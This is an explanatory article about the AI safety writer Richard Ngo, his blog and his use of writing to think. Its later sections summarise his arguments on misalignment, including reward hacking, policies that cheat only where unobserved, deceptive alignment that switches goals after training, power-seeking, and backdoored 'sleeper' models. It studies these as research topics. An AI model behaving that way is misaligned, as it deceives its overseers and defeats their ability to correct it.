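# Richard Ngo's Thinking Complete blog and writing as a tool for thinking

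## What is Thinking Complete, and where did Ngo's writing go next?

Richard Ngo is a researcher and writer on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. He worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, and has been independent since he left OpenAI in November 2024. He began his personal blog, Thinking Complete, around the time of his master's degree and filled it with essays on philosophy, politics, machine learning and many other subjects. The name looks like a play on "Turing complete", computer scientists' term for a system that can carry out any computation. Most of what he has written since has appeared on the discussion sites LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, on Twitter (now X), and in two newsletters.

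### AGI and alignment

Two terms recur in much of this writing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Ngo acknowledges that this definition is loose. When Daniel Filan (2022) interviewed him for episode 13 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Ngo called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that people know roughly what it is but not how it works. He suggested that a general system might cope with many kinds of environment, learn a new task from a couple of demonstrations, or act coherently over weeks and months. He thought these abilities were connected, because a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but memorisation isn't enough when data are scarce or the task is long.

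Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In late 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Ngo explained why he thought this would be hard in an interview with Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In older machine learning, engineers trained a model on a task and got a model that did that task, but newer systems can often do tasks that nobody trained them for. If this continues until a system can run a company with little or no practice, Ngo argued, the most plausible way for it to do well is to model the world and work out which actions lead to which outcomes. Such a system will produce plans its makers never thought of, such as raising money and paying people to carry out some step, so it matters a great deal exactly which outcome it is aiming for. A system that mostly copies its training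 data will stay roughly within what people expect, but a planner with a slightly wrong aim may find that deceiving or harming people is a useful step. Ngo added that the size of the problem depends on how capable these systems become, and that he saw no particular limit to that.

Ngo is best known for conceptual alignment research, which relies on arguments and definitions rather than experiments or proofs. He settled on it after a few years and a job that didn't suit him.

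### Career

Ngo arrived at Oxford in late 2014 to study computer science and philosophy. There he joined effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible. He moved towards AI safety while he was a member. He took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge in 2017-18, interned at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects, and then spent two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He described this career in *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), a retrospective he wrote as a PhD student.

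At DeepMind he worked with Jan Leike on early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, that the team did most of this work in toy environments, where simulated robots hopped around or tried to find their way through mazes. In hindsight, he was struck by how little anyone there was doing with language.

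The job suited him badly. A research engineer's work was mostly detailed tasks, such as implementing a specific algorithm, debugging code or scaling up an experiment. Ngo had enjoyed studying computer science and machine learning, but high-level philosophical argument had drawn him to AI safety, and the daily work didn't excite him. He recalled in the retrospective that even while DeepMind employed him to do engineering, he was "significantly more productive at philosophical AI safety work", because he found it so much more motivating. He doubted he could ever have been a world-class research engineer or research scientist, but hoped he could be a world-class philosopher. He also worried that the same traits that had made him care about these problems made him less effective in the role.

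This account deserves some caution because Ngo was writing about himself just after switching to philosophy, when he had every reason to find the switch sensible. He also thinks he is unusually low in conscientiousness and may therefore overrate how much passion matters for people who aren't. One commenter under the post had stayed in philosophy, discovered almost by accident that he was good at things he had no training in, and wished he had explored more. Another asked whether Ngo would have done better to skip engineering altogether. Ngo said no, since the technical ideas he picked up at DeepMind had been valuable to him. His regret was about a path he didn't take. If he had been able to commit to a machine learning PhD back then, he might have done it despite his doubts about the fit, and it would probably have gone badly.

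It had also bothered Ngo at DeepMind that the field didn't make much more sense from the inside, as he had assumed it would. Its basic premises still contained open questions and some mistakes. The questions he mentioned to Hsu were what people mean by AGI and what the arguments about existential risk rest on. He decided to leave before he had an offer from OpenAI, and spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence. By early 2021 he had also published *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a long report on the case for taking existential risk from AGI seriously.

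In 2021 he dropped the PhD and joined OpenAI to work on AI governance, which involves studying and designing rules, institutions and agreements for AI development. When he spoke to Wiblin, his team was trying to make old ideas about international agreements concrete. They were asking what, if several countries agreed on standards for AI development, those countries could measure, how they could enforce the standards, and what inspectors could verify about a large training run or the chips it ran on. He also kept working on alignment. He described his job to Hsu as that of a "futurist". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had messaged him on Facebook because he wanted one, and the two met fairly regularly. Ngo had little of the usual pressure to produce a particular kind of research. He thought DeepMind, which cared more about academic credentials at the time, would have been unlikely to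 create such a role. The philosophical work he had previously done alongside an engineering job was now more or less his job.

Ngo resigned on a Wednesday in November 2024, almost certainly the 13th. Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* places his resignation three weeks after the departure of his colleague Miles Brundage, which Meyer (2024) covered on 24 October in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. In his message to colleagues, Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, but that his many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months made it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world". Those months began with the board firing Altman, who quickly returned. Later, Ilya Sutskever and Ngo's old DeepMind colleague Leike left OpenAI, where they had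 together led the work on aligning future systems.

His more general complaint concerned OpenAI's mission, which he summarised as making AGI go well. The "making AGI" part seemed on track to him, but he had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to making it go well, especially to preventing risks to humanity's existence. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, which identified Brundage as Ngo's boss, reported that Ngo told colleagues he had "really enjoyed" his time there and planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment.

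### The blog

Thinking Complete predates all of these jobs except, perhaps, the internship. Its first post is called "Hello world", and the earliest month named in any title on the blog's *Archive* page is January 2018. Ngo has said that he shifted from reading about issues to writing about them during his master's year. The blog must have begun in or very near that academic year.

Ngo sorted his posts under eleven headings on the archive page. AI safety is one of them, but much of the blog is about other subjects, including ethics, history and geography, and psychology and culture. The philosophy of science section has essays on scientific explanation, on epistemic modesty, and against "strong bayesianism", the view that ideal reasoning always consists of updating probabilities. The ethics posts include "Is death bad?", "Characterising utopia" and "Utilitarianism and its discontents". In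 the politics posts, he defended a version of liquid democracy, a voting system in which citizens can hand their votes to delegates, and told readers they should be angry about the housing crisis. The blog also has reviews of *Why Nations Fail*, *The Technology Trap* and *The Female Eunuch*, two theatre reviews, and a list of 25 favourite poems.

Ngo was a student when he wrote the machine learning posts, and they look like a student's work. He introduced deep learning, compared backpropagation (the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors) with what neuroscientists know about the brain, and summarised batches of papers. He wrote one essay on why deep learning works and another on reasons to be sceptical of it. The same list includes a project on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text.

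Ngo also wrote a series called "Topics on my mind", with each post titled only by its month. He published posts for January, February, March, May and December of 2018. The format doesn't require a thesis, so it suits someone who wants to get into the habit of writing before he has a settled subject. Ngo seems to have kept the habit even though he didn't keep to a monthly schedule, since he also posted "Reflections on one year of blogging".

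The end of the blog is harder to date than the beginning. Ngo was certainly using it in September 2019, when he posted *Seven habits towards highly effective minds* (2019), a short list of mental habits such as asking for specific examples and betting on one's beliefs. Another post summarizes his other projects from 2020. After that, the best evidence is where he directed readers. When Filan asked him in March 2022 how listeners could follow his research, Ngo named the Alignment Forum and Twitter but not the blog. Later that year, Wiblin introduced him as a prolific writer and listed his venues as published papers, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and Twitter. This doesn't prove that he had stopped posting, and some of the undated posts in the archive may well be later than 2020, but by 2022 he evidently didn't expect to reach his readers through Thinking Complete.

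### The forums and the newsletters

The move was gradual, and for a while Ngo posted the same piece in two places. *Seven habits*, for example, is also on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that he had been reading since high school. He told Filan that he put most of his informal research on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong. This was work he wanted specialists to see without first turning it into a paper.

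Ngo has used the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, for pieces about the movement and careers in it. The discussion of his retrospective is an example of what such a site can add to a personal blog. Readers argued with his advice on career choice, and a member of 80,000 Hours clarified the organisation's advice on personal fit. Ngo replied that any lessons he drew were "inherently overfitted to my experience", so he welcomed other people's data.

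He used Twitter to announce work and to post what he called more miscellaneous thoughts. The online book *Where Are We Going* follows a quotation from him with a line that seems to come from his Twitter profile: "ex @googledeepmind / @openai, now thinking in public". Thinking in public means publishing ideas while still working them out, so that readers can correct them. The phrase reasonably describes what he had been doing since "Hello world".

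The blog's closest successor is Mind the Future, a Substack newsletter that also covers large subjects but has far fewer posts. Reletter's *Mind the Future*, a directory page captured in late 2025, lists 11 issues and gives the schedule as "infrequently". In one issue, Ngo argued that people very often underrate the power of their own side and overrate that of their enemies, a habit he named "underdog bias". In October 2025 he released the *21st Century Civilization curriculum*, a reading course on Western politics in eleven weekly parts that he drew up with the writer Samo Burja, on both the newsletter and LessWrong. He had written about politics on the blog from early on, but by now the subject had a larger audience and higher stakes. In 2026, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the LessWrong page where he keeps his brief posts, he described how a research organisation had withdrawn a job offer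 over his public political opinions.

### Fiction

Since mid-2023 Ngo has also written stories about possible futures. In *Stories*, his collection on LessWrong, he gives a reason for using the form: "it forces concreteness". To write a story about AI transforming society, a writer has to decide what somebody sees in the morning and what it is like to be that person, or that AI, which an essay can leave out. He sorts his stories into traditional short stories, fables that explore an idea more directly, and "AI autofiction", which describes the world from the perspective of a future AI and assumes more technical knowledge. One of them, "The King and the Golem", is about trust and won the $1,500 first prize in a contest for fables about AI, according to the organisers' announcement, *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*.

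Ngo publishes his stories in a separate newsletter, Narrative Ark, which has 26 issues according to Reletter's *Narrative Ark*. In December 2025 the small publisher Encour Press published his first collection, *The Gentle Romance*, which has 22 stories in 224 pages. Ngo explained in *Book Announcement* (2025) that most of them are revised versions of the best stories he had already posted online.

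## How does Ngo use writing to think, and does writing help thinking?

In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, Ngo calls his move from reading to writing "the big shift" and wishes he had made it sooner. He couldn't contribute much at first, but he says the practice gave him a mindset and skills that became vital to his career. He says it also taught him that the frontiers of knowledge are often much closer than he had thought, though he thinks the hard part is picking the right one.

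When something seemed to be missing from effective altruism, Ngo used to wonder why the people responsible hadn't done it. By 2021 he had a producer's mindset and was also asking why he hadn't done it himself. He most wanted to contribute scrutiny of the movement's basic assumptions, which he had been bad at as a reader. While deciding whether to go into AI safety, he accepted several arguments that he later came to think were false, because he never analysed them closely enough to notice a problem. This is an easy mistake for a reader, who can agree with an argument for years without having to state it.

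This is one man's recollection. Over the same period, his degree and then his job at DeepMind would have taught him a good deal about the field's open questions even if he had never written a post.

### Bungee jumping

In March 2022 Filan asked Ngo what doing research was like for him. Ngo compared it to bungee jumping. He goes as high as he can in abstraction, jumps down to get back in touch with the ground, and then tries to carry what he found there as far back up as he can. He was hiring at the time and wanted people who were comfortable with high-level abstractions but wary of how these might break down.

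Ngo had made a jump of this kind earlier in the same interview. Filan had raised a very abstract worry: if mistreating people would help an AI do better on its training objective, and a human can think of that strategy, then a smarter system can too, and training should favour systems that use it. Ngo responded with the example of dogs. People have bred dogs for a long time, and in some stylised sense breeders reward a dog that takes over the world. Nobody worries about this, because in practice breeding doesn't push dogs' motivations in that direction. Returning to the abstract question, Ngo suggested that the extreme optimum of a reward function might not matter much for what training produces, even in systems significantly more intelligent than humans. The risky step is generalising from dogs to these systems, because dogs can't think of the plan at all and Filan was asking about systems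 that can.

### A worked example

Ngo was describing conceptual research in general, and he can evidently do it aloud. The steps are easier to check in a short essay, such as *Against strong bayesianism*, which he had posted by the end of April 2020. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

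Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 20% chance, then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, they should raise their estimate to 33%. Ngo accepted this as statistics, but he questioned whether the ideal Bayesian, who applies the rule perfectly to every possible hypothesis, is a useful model for thinking about AGI or about how people should reason.

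Ngo's example was Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary AI that is just a gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table already contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, so for a million years Blockhead would act just like an ideal superintelligence. Ngo argued that studying it would still be a bad way to understand advanced AI, because nobody could ever build it and, more importantly, because looking up answers isn't thinking. He concluded that the "idealised version" of a process may be a different type of thing from the process itself. He applied this to the ideal Bayesian, which, unlike a person thinking about a hard question, has to consider every way the universe could be. In practice that means listing every possible computer program and working out how each universe unfolds up to the moment when the evidence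 arrives.

The second half is a dialogue between Alice, who is literal-minded and tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian, and Bob, a Bayesian who keeps telling her not to. She proposes to ignore old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian has already absorbed it, and Bob calls that silly. She offers to calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and he tells her not to bother. She suggests that she needn't test her hypotheses by making predictions, because an ideal reasoner gains nothing from making them in advance. Bob explains that she is biased and that predictions help protect her from this. By the end he recommends habits like starting from base rates and updating often, which people can defend without mentioning ideal reasoners. Ngo's final claim is milder than his opening one. He thinks most of the habits that people call Bayesian are useful, but wants each to be judged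 on its own merits.

Readers got Ngo to change several things. The first title was *Against bayesianism*, and he added "strong", with a definition at the top, to make clear which position he was attacking. He had also endorsed the view that Block's own arguments from Blockhead were deeply flawed. A commenter quoted Block's paper, which used Blockhead to show that two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent. This was more or less Ngo's own point. Ngo admitted that he had relied on a "cached thought" about what Block was trying to do and should have checked. He cut the criticism of Block and kept the argument. Another reader complained that he hadn't rebutted a line he quoted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on LessWrong made Bayesian ideas popular there. This bothered Ngo for a while, and he eventually replaced the line with another from Yudkowsky that suited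 his criticism better, without changing his argument.

Ngo did not change the text in response to the most damaging objection. A commenter remarked, with some sarcasm, that by Ngo's reasoning scientists should also give up linear approximations, thermodynamics and big-O analysis, which compares how the running times of algorithms grow on very large inputs. All of these work, even though they describe a limit that no real system reaches. Ngo replied that he didn't know how to come up with general rules for which abstractions are useful, and that he needed to think more about big-O. This leaves a real hole in the essay, because Blockhead shows that an idealisation can mislead, but Ngo needed to show that this particular one does. The dialogue makes a start on this. He told another reader that a thorough critique, at least of how AI safety researchers use such models, would take much more effort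 than he had time for.

He returned to the question four years later in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). This time he split the Bayesian position into five claims and rejected the first, that ideal reasoning deals in propositions that are either true or false. He wants people to reason with models instead, which can be closer to the truth or further from it. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, and so that there are no mountains. Someone who treats the sphere as a model can accept that implication within the model, and add that the model is good for astronomy but bad for deciding where to ski.

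Another of his examples is the Bayesian practice of measuring evidence in bits, each of which rules out half of the remaining possibilities. This makes sense for guessing a stranger's name. But thirty bits are enough to cut a billion candidates down to one. Ngo points out that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one bit towards uniting quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have succeeded many times over. He concludes that most scientific work consists of building models, and that Bayesianism is a special case for when all the candidates are already known and exactly one of them is true.

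The later essay is better, mainly because it proposes something. John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, raised a serious objection to it, calling degrees of truth a step in the wrong direction. If Ngo claims that a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off he might be, not how true his claim is.

### Gaps, records and corrections

Writing could have helped Ngo here in three ways. He may notice a gap in an argument when he has to put it into sentences. Once the argument is written down, he has a fixed version to revise. And other people can tell him where he is wrong. Only the third requires readers, though people who recommend blogging tend not to distinguish the three.

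Ngo described the first two himself in November 2020, when he posted *My intellectual influences* in response to a friend's question about his reading. He wrote that the exercise had "forced me to pin down what I think I learned" from each book, and that he expected it to help him track later changes in his views. He could have done both in a private notebook. He also wrote that books such as *Guns, Germs and Steel* had helped persuade him that technology and economics determine the course of history, but that others had since pushed him towards giving culture and ideas more weight.

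He also worried that some of what he had written was "post-hoc confabulation", a story he made up afterwards about how he came to his views. Writing does little to prevent this, because a fluent paragraph about one's reasons feels much the same whether or not it is true. Similarly, Ngo stated his false claim about Block in clear sentences and noticed nothing wrong with it. Having to persuade a particular sceptic probably exposes more flaws than writing for nobody. Ngo told Filan that trying to explain his views on AI governance to Yudkowsky made him realise how much detail they lacked.

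Ngo's two essays on Bayesianism show how writing can keep a record of his thinking over several years. He no longer thinks the 2020 essay was great, but he values it as a marker of where he had got to. A public post isn't automatically a better record than a private file, though. Ngo edited the essay in place, and his original passage about Block is still in the thread only because the commenter who objected had copied it.

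Writers need other people to correct their mistakes, but they can sometimes get those corrections before publishing. Ngo thanked five people for comments on drafts of his retrospective. Publishing also reaches people he wouldn't have known to ask. He didn't suspect that he was wrong about Block, so he had no reason to send a draft to somebody who knew the paper. The same thread includes a mention of an earlier critique of Bayesianism by the writer David Chapman, which Ngo wished he had remembered and built on. Other comments may have been less useful to him, such as a long exchange about whether trusting Bayes' rule resembles believing in God.

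### Experiments on writing and learning

Ngo can't compare himself with a version of himself who kept reading but never wrote, but education researchers can make roughly that comparison with schoolchildren. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay's *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (2020) pooled 56 experiments on pupils in grades 1 to 12. In each experiment, some pupils wrote about the material as part of their lessons, and researchers tested everyone before and after. The paper excluded studies that gave one group more teaching time or different content, lost over a fifth of their participants, or used school grades to measure learning.

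The experiments covered 6,235 pupils, according to *Learning through writing* (2023), a review by Clearing House Unterricht, a German research group that assesses evidence on teaching. Of the studies, 73% compared writing with no writing, and the rest compared more writing with less.

Pupils who wrote learned more, with an average effect of g = 0.30 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41). Here g is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. An effect of 0.30 means that more than 61% of the pupils who wrote scored above the comparison group's average. The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for writing during math class* calls this a medium boost, whereas Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, calls the usual benefit small and warns that the data "can go both ways". Sixteen years earlier, *The effects of school-based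 writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) had called the research ambiguous. The newer estimate is higher than earlier averages and rests on more studies, so there is decent evidence that writing helps pupils a bit.

There is much less evidence about what kind of writing to do. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) gives an effect of 0.42 for argumentative texts, which are mostly what Ngo writes, and 0.34 for informational ones. This is weak evidence that writing arguments helps more, because the first figure comes from only seven studies and the intervals overlap almost completely (0.17 to 0.67 against 0.09 to 0.60). Graham and colleagues also found no feature of the writing tasks that made a reliable difference.

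One experiment that Clearing House Unterricht describes comes closer to what Ngo does, because it tested writing about the same subject twice. In 2004 Hand, Hohenshell and Prain had 73 tenth-graders write a 500-word textbook article explaining a topic in biotechnology to younger students. Half of the classes then wrote a newspaper article developing the same ideas, while the others did worksheets and similar tasks. The groups were level after the first article. After the second, the pupils who wrote it were ahead by 0.70 standard deviations, and eight weeks later by 1.09. These effects are very large, but they come from four classes, so a good teacher or a lively class could account for part of the gap. Both groups also got feedback on their writing that they could use, so the study can't show how much the corrections contributed.

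All of these pupils composed their own text, but writers can now leave that to a chatbot. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used EEG to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worse at recalling what they had written. Some of these differences persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

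The evidence for a lasting debt is thin. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for the last session, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, argued for a more conservative reading of the results. Weak connectivity is also hard to interpret, because it may simply reflect that people who hand over part of a task have less to do. The poor recall is more informative, since someone who can't remember an argument can't notice the gaps in it. If the finding holds up, a researcher who gets a chatbot to draft an essay will have something to publish and may still attract corrections, but will lose much of the benefit of working the argument out.

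The school experiments apply only partly to Ngo, because they measured how well pupils learned things their teachers already knew. His early summaries of machine learning papers were exercises of that kind, and the evidence supports them fairly well. It has much less bearing on an essay about whether ideal Bayesians are a good model for AGI, because nobody knows the answer yet. A pupil who isn't writing may also be filling in a worksheet, while a researcher who isn't writing may be running an experiment or arguing with a colleague, and could easily learn more that way. A better way to judge whether Ngo's essays led him to good ideas is to look at what other alignment researchers did with them.

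## What did the writing contribute to alignment research?

Ngo has spent much of his career trying to work out the best argument that AGI will be misaligned. He gave a long answer in 2020, defended his doubts about other people's arguments in 2021, and wrote a new answer with two co-authors in 2022. His more recent essays are mostly about what kind of research and what theory of agency are needed to address misalignment.

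### The second species argument

Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles*, a report of about 15,000 words, in September 2020. He wrote it because the existing arguments didn't satisfy him. The early ones had less to do with modern machine learning, and the later ones were short and scattered. He told Filan that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't engage with machine learning, and that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* spends little time on why the risks would arise. Explaining the problem "just was nobody's job for a while", he said. He had planned only to summarise other people's arguments, but ended up mostly giving his own views. According to *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, he first circulated the report as a Google Doc and later published most of the substantial comments.

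The basic thought is that humans control the world because intelligence lets them coordinate and build technology. If AIs become better at both and don't want to obey, humanity may end up as the second most powerful species on Earth. Russell had already called this the gorilla problem, so the picture wasn't new. Ngo's contribution was to split it into four premises that people could dispute one at a time:

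1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. By default these goals will conflict with ours, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. The AIs would gain control of humanity's future through their intelligence, technology and coordination.

The argument needs all four, so its probability is a product:

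P(all four) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1,2) × P(4|1,2,3)

Ngo didn't assign probabilities to these premises. But if each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be 41% likely to hold. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he said he was most confident that people would build such AIs and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals.

Ngo had good reasons to doubt the agency premise. A system can be good at something without having goals, as insects are when they build complex societies by instinct. In the chapter on agency in *AGI safety from first principles*, he listed six abilities that a goal-directed system needs. It understands that it is part of the world, considers many plans, judges them by their outcomes, cares about distant effects, commits to a single plan, and adapts that plan when things change. A system can have each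 ability to a greater or lesser degree. A GPS navigator, for example, has some ability to judge routes by their outcomes but very little of the other five.

Ngo thought a system would develop these abilities only if training selected for them, not just by becoming more intelligent. He could imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer and still has none of the six, much as the human visual system does sophisticated processing without pursuing any goals. But training in open-ended environments rewards long-term planning, and companies will want agentic AIs because they are more useful. Goals can also extend beyond the setting in which they developed. For example, some people care about what happens several centuries from now, although evolution never selected for that.

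Ngo worried that this reasoning was too anthropomorphic. He answered that people expect AGI to matter because of human history, and that humans succeeded through both their intelligence and their drive to survive and thrive. This is a good reason to study what will motivate AIs, but much weaker evidence that anything will motivate them the way survival motivates people.

Other researchers mainly used the report as an introduction. One commenter said it was the explanation he would have written if he had spent a huge amount of time on it, and he was glad he no longer had to. Carlsmith, who wrote his own long report on power-seeking AI, has called the second species argument the most succinct case for AI risk, but also "very far from airtight logic".

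### The debate with Yudkowsky

In autumn 2021, Ngo debated alignment in writing with Yudkowsky, who thought almost everyone in the field was underestimating the problem. Nate Soares moderated the discussion for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky worked. MIRI published the transcripts, along with later conversations that included other researchers and covered other subjects, such as US-China coordination.

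The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the first conversation in *Practically a Book Review* (2022). He noted that both men accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI might arrive soon, could destroy the world, and probably would malfunction badly unless somebody designed it not to. They disagreed about what its first builders could safely do with it. Yudkowsky thought they would need to stop everyone else from building a dangerous version, and his example of a big enough act was releasing nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips AI developers depend on. This raised the question of whether an AI could be capable enough to help with something like that without being dangerous itself.

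Ngo hoped that an AI could be highly capable without pursuing goals of its own. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he began by observing that AIs had solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected. His strongest example in the debate was an imaginary planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal, then outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. It doesn't carry out the plan, and it may have no aims for the real world.

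Yudkowsky granted that this planner would be somewhat safer, but he doubted that training would produce it, since evolution selected animals for genetic fitness and didn't get animals that explicitly try to maximise it. More importantly, he argued that the danger comes from searching for plans that work, not from caring about reality. If someone describes the real world to the planner as its hypothetical situation, it will produce the same dangerous plan that an agent would have made. And if that plan is a design for nanomachines that nobody can check, the people who build them will be carrying out the plan themselves.

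Ngo then suggested that plans are partly cooperative and partly adversarial toward whoever executes them, and that keeping only a plan's broad details might make the adversarial part much smaller. But he agreed that the two parts don't differ in kind and that nobody could separate them. Yudkowsky compared the idea to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts.

Alexander had once found the argument for such tools convincing, but Yudkowsky talked him out of it. Alexander imagined a perfect text predictor that could be asked to complete a paper that solves alignment. It could also predict every move of a malevolent superintelligence, so it must contain an accurate model of one. Alexander still couldn't say whether the chance of such a tool turning into an agent was 50% or 99%. He also didn't know whether there is a range of intelligence in which an AI is smart enough to be useful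 but not smart enough to escape. That question matters a lot for Ngo's argument, which only needed one such range to exist. Yudkowsky showed that safe and dangerous planners are similar, but he didn't show that a safe one is impossible to build.

According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed in the second round mainly about whether ideas like recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better AIs, apply to the real world. Yudkowsky thought they did, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

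Ngo told Filan that the debate mainly showed him that his optimism about AI governance lacked detail, and that he had underestimated how much Yudkowsky's position rested on a few deep abstractions that fit together. The first realization led him to start working on a research agenda for AI governance. Ngo, Rohin Shah and others had tried hard but failed to find Yudkowsky's precise argument from utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, to conclusions about AGI. Ngo came to think that no such argument was available, and that Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point towards a future theory of intelligence that he couldn't yet state.

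This changes how to read one of Ngo's objections from 2020, that the concept of a utility function predicts very little because almost any behaviour maximises one. He was right, but Yudkowsky wasn't relying on the concept in the way Ngo had assumed. This defence of Yudkowsky is uncomfortable, though, because nobody can check a theory that doesn't exist yet.

### The argument in deep learning terms

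Ngo posted the first version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the forums in August 2022. He described it as a translation of earlier arguments about misalignment. He took its framing, which follows one imaginary training process, from a report by Ajeya Cotra. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) turned the post into a paper of the same name and kept revising it as new results came in. The peer-reviewed version (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) appeared as a position paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

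They cited *First Principles* as an example of work that had treated deep learning very informally and barely engaged with its literature. Ngo had meant the 2020 report to cover AIs built in very different ways. This time the three assumed that developers would pretrain one large network on a great deal of data, then fine-tune it on many computer-based tasks with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result is a policy, the field's word for a system that chooses actions.

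People giving feedback reward what looks good to them, which isn't always what they want. In one experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to sit between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. A supervisor who notices this behaviour, called reward hacking, can penalise it.

That gets harder once the policy has situational awareness, the ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as how its developers train it and what its supervisors look for. Ngo and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on difficult questions about such facts, and it answered 85% correctly. A policy with enough of this knowledge can behave well in general and cheat only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Supervisors who punish the cheating they catch may then teach it to cheat more subtly.

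In another toy experiment, agents earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered boxes instead, the agents still competently collected keys they had no use for. Ngo and colleagues suggested as a rule of thumb that policies tend to learn whichever goals are most consistently correlated with reward, which may not include the intended goal. For example, if supervisors reliably reward answers they wrongly believe, a policy earns more reward by being convincing than by being truthful. A policy might also learn to care about the recorded reward itself, or about acquiring resources, since many tasks require them.

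Finally, a policy with a large enough goal has an incentive to seek power, because resources and survival help with nearly any goal. It also has an incentive to do well in training, because high reward makes people more likely to deploy it and makes training less likely to change its goals. The paper illustrates this with a small model. Developers train a policy on a reward R\*, for which the best action is always a\*, but the policy has its own goal R, for which the best immediate action is a different one, a_R. A short-sighted policy takes a_R and gets a low reward, so training alters it until it takes a\*. A far-sighted policy takes a\* throughout training to preserve R, then switches to a_R once training is over. Until then, it behaves the same way as a policy whose goal is R\*. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

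This argument is more specific than the one from 2020. Ngo had already given several reasons to expect misaligned goals, including the complexity of human desires, the lack of good tools for shaping an AI's goals, and the chance that training would reward seeking influence. With Chan and Mindermann, he added a step-by-step account of how one way of training AIs could produce such goals and then protect them. Even an AI that understood people perfectly well could end up with misaligned goals, because training selects goals that score well, whether or not the developers intended them. The reassurance he had drawn from dog breeding a few months earlier doesn't answer this argument, which requires only that a bad goal can go along with high reward for long enough, not that training pushes a policy towards the extreme optimum of its reward.

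The agency premise is still the weak point. Ngo and colleagues took no firm view on how far existing networks had goals of their own. They cited networks that had learned to plan routes or predict the results of their actions without being designed to, and expected such planning to become much more common as developers trained AIs on longer tasks. They also conceded that a policy might learn good goals along with the bad ones, and that the good ones might restrain it. But they worried about loopholes: if a policy's goals are to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some dishonest ones that its idea of honesty allows.

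Later versions of the paper included two new pieces of evidence on deception, but neither fully supports the claim. GPT-4 could tell with 100% accuracy which news articles might have been in its pretraining data and which were too recent. A deceptive policy needs a similar ability, but it would have to recognise the end of fine-tuning, which this test didn't measure. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well during training and badly once the date in the prompt showed that they were in use. This behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. The experiment shows that deceptive behaviour can persist, but the researchers trained it in deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

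### The course

Ngo also turned the argument into a course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which he designed to make the core ideas of alignment as accessible as possible. Participants worked through a set curriculum and discussed it weekly in small groups with a facilitator for a couple of months. By March 2022 the course was on its third cohort and had a parallel programme on AI governance. People who didn't enrol could also use the reading lists.

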